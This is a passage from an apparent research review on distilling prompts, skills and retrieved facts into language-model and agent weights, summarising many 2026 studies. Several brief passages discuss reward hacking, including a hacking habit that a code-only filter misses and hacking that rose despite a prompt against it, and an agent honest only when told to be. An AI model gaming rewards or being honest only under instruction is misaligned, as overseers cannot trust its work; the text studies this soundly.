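Notes written by the 8-billion-parameter model made smaller models worse at maths when placed in their context. But the same small models improved when they were distilled from the larger model with the notes in its context. Training can therefore instil a behaviour in a model that could not have produced it from the context alone.

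### When the student lacks what the teacher knows

Context distillation can also make a model worse. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied models that reason at length before answering. The teacher was a copy of the student that could also see the worked solution to each maths problem. All five models they trained on one set of maths problems got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent.

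Showing the teacher the solution caused the damage. The smallest model's score rose to 39.2 per cent when a larger teacher trained it without seeing the solution, and fell to 35.0 per cent when the same teacher could see it. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

A teacher that is given the solution doesn't need to check its work or try another approach, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model writes when it is about to do either. The students learned to write these words less often and to give shorter answers, but they didn't have the solution, which had made it safe for the teacher to be brief. They often did as well as before or better when they had to be brief, but did worse when they had room for long reasoning.

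Some loss is unavoidable when the context changes from problem to problem. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that if training uses the forward version of the divergence, which swaps the student's and teacher's roles in the formula, the best possible student matches the teacher's average over all the possible contexts. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher is 99 per cent sure of step A in 70 per cent of problems and 99 per cent sure of step B in the rest, and the student can't tell these problems apart. The best possible student would choose A about 70 per cent of the time.

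With the reverse divergence, the best student instead averages the teacher's log-odds and chooses A 86 per cent of the time, so it is more confident than it should be. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) similarly argues that this kind of training leads to overconfident models.

A fixed system prompt doesn't have this problem, because there is only one context to average over. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, proposes a rule of thumb for both cases, that context is riskier to distil the more it presupposes the solution. By this rule, it should be fairly safe to distil a general disposition such as honesty from a prompt, but not confidence that depends on inside information.

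### When the context comes back

If a model has fully absorbed a prompt, giving it the prompt again should change nothing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this in 14 combinations of models and tasks, using on-policy distillation. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered the distilled model's performance. Before training, a medical prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 60.0 to 73.2 per cent. After distillation, the model scored 74.8 per cent without the prompt and 65.3 per cent with it.

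The training objective covers only what the student does without the context, so its behaviour with the context can drift. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the two. Llama-3.2-3B then scored 74.7 per cent without the medical prompt and 75.3 per cent with it.

They also measured harm, which is how often a student fails with the context on problems it solves without it. The penalty reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, but some of the original figures exaggerate the problem. In one version of Frozen Lake, harm was 41.2 per cent, but the students played each game once and with some randomness. The student lost about 47 per cent of its games with the prompt, so harm would also have been about 47 per cent if winning with the prompt were unrelated to winning without it. The medical results don't have this weakness, since the model always gave its most probable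 answer. All the results come from single training runs.

The penalty can also remove a benefit, because it makes the model behave alike with and without the prompt even when the prompted behaviour is better. In another version of Frozen Lake, the prompt still helped after distillation, and the penalty cut the success rate with the prompt from 86.5 to 70.1 per cent.

These tasks measure skill, not honesty or restraint, so they don't show that putting a safety prompt back would make a model less safe. But a developer who distils a safety prompt into a model and later adds the prompt back for extra protection should test the model with the prompt in place.

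### Lamarck's predictions and Baldwin's

Training on prompted answers without the prompt is closer to Lamarckian inheritance than to the Baldwin effect, so some of the Baldwin effect's predictions don't apply. In Mayley's equation, a learned behaviour becomes inborn only if having to learn it is a disadvantage. Here the behaviour moves into the weights even if using the prompt has no disadvantage. The hiding effect is also reversed, because a stronger prompt creates a larger gap between the answers and the model's unprompted behaviour, so training changes the model more. Baldwin's creatures had to manage the behaviour themselves before it could become inborn, but the small models that couldn't use the larger model's notes show that this isn't necessary here.

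One of the two predictions that survive is that selection can't remove what it can't detect. A fruit fly's normal development hides harmful gene variants from selection, and a filter that checks only the code can similarly miss a habit of thinking about hacks. This prediction holds however traits are inherited, because it depends only on what the selection measures.

A behaviour can become fixed only if it suits the circumstances in which it will appear. Fernando and colleagues' Lamarckian cheetahs had to alternate between running forwards and backwards, but learned only to run backwards. Kaur and colleagues' students had a similar difficulty because they inherited a confident style that suited a teacher that could see the solution.

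Genetic assimilation is a reasonable name for the outcome, though it fits less well where restoring the prompt does harm. More importantly, none of these experiments establishes entrenchment, which also requires the behaviour to become harder to undo. Researchers could test for this by taking two models that hack equally often, one that learned from prompted answers and one that learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and training both on honest code and honest reasoning. If the first model took longer to stop hacking, the prompt would have done more than speed up the learning.

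## Agents trained with skill prompts and retrieval

Context distillation moves a behaviour into the weights by removing the prompt before training. Developers of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often leave skill prompts and retrieved text in place during training instead. The agent may eventually learn to work as well without this help, or it may come to depend on it and fail when it is removed.

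Much of this help comes as skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads into its context when a task requires them. For example, a skill might describe how to debug a program or how to extract a table from a document.

### The same actions with and without the skill

In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) made a fairly direct comparison between keeping skill instructions in the training data and removing them. They started with 3.4 million records of agents working for real users. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2 per cent of these. From the best of that group, they made two versions of a training set. One kept everything. For the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped to remove the request for the skill, the instructions returned and any discussion of them, leaving the task and the agent's later actions.

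The researchers tested the trained models on 348 tasks, each starting just before the original agent had loaded a skill. They counted how often a model still tried to load one, and another model scored its work from 1 to 5:

| Model size and training | Leftover skill calls | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, no extra training | 16.7% | |
| 8 billion, skills kept | 44.5% | +0.42 |
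| 8 billion, skills removed | 2.6% | +1.23 |
| 72 billion, no extra training | 33.6% | |
| 72 billion, skills kept | 59.5% | −0.37 |
| 72 billion, skills removed | 0.9% | +0.45 |

The quality scores are better evidence of leaning than the jump in skill calls. When the records kept the calls, training rewarded the model for imitating them, so it learned to make more. Both versions of the records contained the same later actions, which makes the quality scores more comparable. When the instructions stayed in context, the 8B model gained about a third as much and the 72B model got worse. The test may exaggerate the difference, because each model had at most three rounds per task, and one that used a round to ask for a skill had fewer left. Liu and colleagues also trained each model only once.

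Removing the skills made the models less likely to ask for one even when they needed it. Some tasks need a skill because it contains private information or access to a particular system, which the model could not have stored. On 228 such tasks, the 8B model went from asking for a skill in 50.0 per cent of cases to 13.2 per cent, and the 72B model went from 65.4 to 7.0 per cent. Both had apparently learned to do without skills in general, whether or not they had absorbed the relevant one.

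Adding one unedited record of skill use for every four edited ones brought these calls back to about their original rates. The leftover calls also returned, to 19.5 and 30.2 per cent, and the quality gains fell to 1.00 and 0.22 points. The paper's headline improvements of 54.4 and 24.8 per cent come from models trained without the unedited records. With them, the improvements were 42.8 and 7.3 per cent.

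### Three ways to withdraw help

*SkillCore* edits finished records. In reinforcement learning, developers can withdraw the help while the agent is still practising.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, remove advice from the agent's context on a fixed schedule. Their main test is ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They have six files of advice for it. Training has three equal stages, with at most six files in context in the first, three in the second and none in the third. Every ten training steps, a program measures the agent's success rate with and without the advice on tasks matched to each file. It drops the files that don't help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit for that stage.

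The finished 3B model succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time without advice and 86.3 per cent with it. When Lu and colleagues instead kept the limit at six files until the end of training, removing the advice afterwards lowered the model's success rate by 13.3 points. A constant limit of three files gave too little help at the start, and training was unstable. This fits Red'ko's simulation, in which strong learning had to come first and then stop.

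But phasing out the advice by the end of training was not enough, and which advice the agent practised with seems to matter as much as when the program removed it. When the program chose files at random within the same limits, the agent succeeded 76.6 per cent of the time with advice and only 62.9 per cent without it, although it too had spent the last third of its training without any.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) object in *SKILLC* that this method measures whether the advice helps but doesn't use that measurement when it updates the weights. All attempts at a task within one update have the same kind of prompt, so the algorithm can't distinguish a success that depended on the advice from one that didn't.

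Their agent therefore makes eight attempts at each task, some with advice and some without, in the same update. A number called the gate controls the mixture:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/0.1))

The gap is the success rate with advice minus the rate without it, smoothed over several measurements. The paper's formulas put the advice in six of the eight attempts when the gap is 20 percentage points, and in one when it is zero. If the gap for a kind of task falls below zero, the program permanently drops the advice for it. The program also limits how many kinds of task can have advice, first to six, then three, then none, so the schedule depends only partly on the gap.

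The algorithm scores each attempt against others made under the same condition as well as against the whole batch. It also adds a bonus to attempts without advice and subtracts the same amount from attempts with it, and this adjustment shrinks as the gap closes. The adjustment is meant to work like Mayley's cost of learning, which favours individuals that can manage without learning. However, unaided attempts get the bonus whether they succeed or fail, and in the standard theory of reinforcement learning, a bonus that doesn't depend on the outcome has almost no average effect on what the model learns. Lin and colleagues do report worse results with a weaker bonus, but I expect most of the benefit to come from the paired attempts, because removing the pairing hurt results more than holding the gate constant did.

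Without advice, the agent succeeded on 90.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.9 per cent for SKILL0. It did worse on the simplest tasks, where the gap was small and the program could withdraw advice too soon. GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives credit to individual steps and uses no skills, scored 90.8 per cent in the same comparison. So skills were not necessary to reach that level on this test.

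*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a direct transfer from the prompted to the unprompted model. The agent first practises without skills, then writes its own by summarising its successes and keeps those that improve its results in paired attempts. In the last phase, the algorithm takes attempts in which the skills helped and trains the model to produce the same actions without the skills in its prompt. It gives more weight to actions that contributed more to success and doesn't train on the reasoning.

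Results from WebShop, a simulated online shop, show why the last phase is needed. After the second phase, the 7B agent succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time with its skills and 71.9 per cent without them. GiGPO alone reached 72.8 per cent, so training with skills had apparently added nothing to what the agent could do unaided, even though it had also practised without them. After the transfer in the last phase, it succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time without skills, though some of that rise may come from the further reinforcement learning in that phase.

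This transfer is a form of context distillation. He and colleagues leave out the reasoning to avoid copying irrelevant text. This might also make the method safer, since reasoning was the most likely carrier of the unwanted habit in the experiment that trained a reward hacker on honest answers.

### Help that finds new behaviour

In the small mathematical model of prompted training, a helpful prompt speeds up reinforcement learning when the model being trained rarely succeeds without it, because the prompt produces a mix of successes and failures to learn from. Most of these agents learn by GRPO, an algorithm that needs such a mix among several attempts at the same task.

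In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) adjust the advice with this in mind. After each update, a separate model edits the advice for each kind of task according to the agent's recent success rate. It adds advice when the rate is below 30 per cent, mostly revises it between 30 and 85 per cent, and trims it above that. When tested on ALFWorld without advice, a 1.5B agent trained this way succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for one trained with ordinary GRPO. For 7B agents, the rates were 89.3 and 71.7 per cent.

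Only part of that improvement came from the advice. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned their agents on demonstrations that taught them to use such advice. With this warm-up but no advice afterwards, the 1.5B agent reached 73.6 per cent on ALFWorld, so the advice itself accounts for about 7 of the 13 points. On WebShop, it accounts for about 5 of the 7B agent's 21 points. A model also has to be able to follow advice to benefit from it: with the advice but no warm-up, the 1.5B agent reached only 47.9 per cent on ALFWorld, far below GRPO with neither.

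Shi and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they trained a 1.5B model from the same starting point with and without a fixed set of skills in its prompt, then tested both versions without skills. The version trained with skills succeeded 23.0 per cent of the time and the other 17.7 per cent. The direction of this difference agrees with the small model, since both success rates were low. But each average comes from five runs that varied by 6 to 8 points, on 16 test tasks, so chance could easily account for the difference.

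The same experiment also measured how much more probable the skills made a set of successful answers. That advantage shrank by 38.3 per cent over 50 training steps, which suggests that training had built part of the skills' effect into the weights. The answers came from only two game files, and most concerned the same credit card and shelf.

*SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a skill to the agent's prompt only when the skill is expected to help. The 8B agent first makes four unaided attempts at a task. The same model then writes four candidate skills based on those attempts. The program scores each skill by how much it would raise the probability of the successful attempts and lower that of the failed ones. If the best skill scores above zero, the agent makes four more attempts with it in the prompt. Otherwise, it makes four more unaided attempts. The model then trains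 on all eight attempts.

On ALFWorld tasks where all four unaided attempts had failed, success over the next four, aided attempts was 21.1 points higher, and where all four had succeeded, it was 2.3 points lower. Chance would produce some of this pattern. An agent that solves a task 30 per cent of the time will fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time, and will then appear to improve on its next four attempts even without help. A separate test avoids this problem by comparing, on the same tasks, different rules for using skills. Success was 61.8 per cent with no skill, 60.1 per cent with a random skill, 63.0 per cent with the highest-scoring skill, and 67.6 per cent when the agent used the highest-scoring skill only if its score was positive.

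Zhong and colleagues later tested the agent without skills on training tasks where skills had helped early on, and it had improved by 16.6 to 65.0 points on four benchmarks. Ordinary practice would also have improved performance on those tasks, so these gains don't measure how much the skills contributed. A better comparison is with a version that learned to write skills but never used them in its attempts. It reached 90.3 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 94.8 per cent for the full method, so practising with well-chosen skills seems to have helped. Choosing skills at random lowered the result to 79.9 per cent, below the 85.6 per cent of plain GRPO.

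### Help that the model leans on

An agent trained with skill prompts and retrieval can depend on them and still have learned some of what they provide. The drop in performance when they are removed measures how much the agent depends on them. To measure how much it has learned from them, researchers need to compare its performance without them to that of an agent trained without them.

SkillRL and Evolving-RL are two methods that normally keep skills available after training. Shi and colleagues tested SkillRL with and without its skills, and Zhong and colleagues did the same for Evolving-RL. These are the success rates, alongside those of SIRI and PATS:

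| Method and model size | Test | With skills | Skills removed | Trained without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, 1.5B | ALFWorld | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| SkillRL, 7B | ALFWorld | 91.4% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| Evolving-RL, 8B | WebShop | 41.8% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Evolving-RL, 8B | ALFWorld | 74.8% | 77.0% | 85.6% |
| SIRI before transfer, 7B | WebShop | 80.5% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| PATS, 1.5B | ALFWorld | 79.1% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
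| PATS, 7B | ALFWorld | 90.0% | 89.3% | 71.7% |

The last column is for GRPO, except in the SIRI row, where it is for GiGPO.

In the worst cases, constant help left the agent less capable by itself than if it had never had any. The small SkillRL agent lost 24.5 points without its skills and fell well below GRPO, and Evolving-RL did the same on WebShop. The larger SkillRL agent also leaned on its skills, but less, and it was still 13 points better than GRPO without them. (Part of that lead may come from a warm-up on demonstrations.)

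The hiding effect can't easily explain the small SkillRL agent's results. In that effect, help removes the pressure to learn by making every attempt succeed, but this agent still failed on more than a quarter of the tasks with its skills in place. That left plenty of failures to learn from, unless it nearly always solved some tasks and never solved others. More likely, what it learned worked mainly alongside the skills, which in the small mathematical model means that the overlap s between prompted and unprompted behaviour was low.

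PATS is harder to reconcile with the prediction that constant help prevents absorption, because its agents had advice available throughout reinforcement learning and then did about as well without it. However, PATS trims the advice as the agent improves, and this partial withdrawal may be enough for absorption. Training the same agents without the trimming would test this. Shi and colleagues trained a 7B WebShop agent whose advice only grew, and it did no better with the advice than without it, but its results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

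The two predictions therefore have unequal support. There is reasonable evidence that good help can lead an agent to behaviour it would otherwise miss, provided the agent can follow it. Agents given constant help often come to depend on it, but some don't, and the size of the model and the kind of advice both seem to matter.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Retrieval raises the same question about facts. If a model can look up a date while it is learning to predict text, storing the date in its weights does less to improve its predictions.

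Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models from the start to look up facts in a database. Such models are also called limited-memory language models. They had a language model go through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and pick out 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. They put the facts in a database and inserted a lookup into the training text wherever one was needed. The trained model learns to write the query, the database supplies the value, and the model continues the text.

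Training excludes the returned value from the loss, the measure of error it minimizes, so the model isn't rewarded for predicting that value. Part of the effect is therefore by design. The hiding effect could account for another part. When the sentence later uses the date, the model can copy it from the lookup, so there is little error left for training to correct by storing the date in the weights.

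A model with 382 million weights gave these results on two tests of factual accuracy, one on writing biographies and one on completing statements:

| Model | Biographies | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup training, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Lookup training, database disabled | 12.8% | 38.5% |

Without its database, the lookup model completed 13.5 percentage points fewer of the statements than the ordinary model, so it had stored less or could no longer use what it had stored. The test was also unfamiliar to the lookup model, because its queries had been answered during training. It still completed more than a third of the statements, so it had stored many of the answers or could guess them.

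In a smaller experiment with invented facts, Zhao and colleagues compared masking the returned values with ordinary training. With ordinary training, the model soon learned to predict the values, while the masked model's error stayed high. The masking therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't measure how much copying from the lookup adds. One could test that by leaving the lookups in the context, counting the returned values in the loss, and checking later whether the model knows the facts without a query. Zhao and colleagues do cite earlier work in which retrieval during training reduced memorisation.

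Keeping facts out of the weights makes them easier to remove. The researchers could remove a model's knowledge of particular invented authors by deleting the relevant facts from the database. This didn't harm the model's other abilities, whereas a standard method that changes the weights did some harm. The equivalent for an unwanted behaviour would be to keep it entirely in a prompt that the developer can delete.

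Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied the trade-off on a larger scale. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, then gave them five retrieved passages with each test question. For a model with N weights, D training tokens and a searchable store of R tokens, they fitted

loss = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

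P is the loss without retrieval, and the other letters are constants estimated separately for each benchmark. The second term is the benefit of retrieval. On seven of the nine benchmarks, this benefit was larger for smaller models and for models with less training per weight, as one would expect if retrieval makes up for what the weights lack. That result concerns the probability of the correct answer, but accuracy on the multiple-choice tests generally improved more in larger and better-trained models, perhaps because they could make better use of the passages.

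The benefit of retrieval levelled off early as the store grew. In the median case, a store with one token per model weight gave 91 per cent of the largest gain, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. In the larger models, retrieving passages from the model's own training data gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of retrieving new ones. Having a passage in context still helps after training on it, evidently because much of its content is hard for the model to recall.

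The study measures how much retrieval still helps these models after ordinary training. None of them had retrieval during training, so the study doesn't show how training with it affects what a model stores.

### From skills and facts to dispositions

Nearly all this evidence concerns skills and facts. None of these eight studies measured honesty, sycophancy or anything similar after the help was removed. No published study seems to have trained an agent with a standing instruction to be honest and then compared it with one trained without the instruction. The recontextualization experiments come closest. In them, reward hacking increased even with a prompt against it in place throughout training, but the scoring rule rewarded the hacks.

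Dispositions may be harder to instil than skills, because task scores can miss their absence. An agent that can't heat an egg without advice fails the task when the advice is removed, and methods such as SKILLC can detect that failure and respond. But an agent that is honest only when told to be may still complete every task.

Readiness to ask for help was the only broad tendency that any of these studies measured. In *SkillCore*, it changed a great deal after training on about 10,000 edited records, and the change spread to skills missing from the training data and to tasks the model could not do properly without a skill. This is a warning for developers who want a model to absorb good behaviour and still consult outside guidance.

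A developer could adapt the paired attempts in SKILLC and SIRI to study dispositions by running each training task with and without the honesty instruction and scoring the answers for honesty as well as success. If answers became more honest in both conditions and the gap between them closed, the model would be internalising the instruction. If answers became more honest only when the instruction was present, the model would still depend on the instruction.
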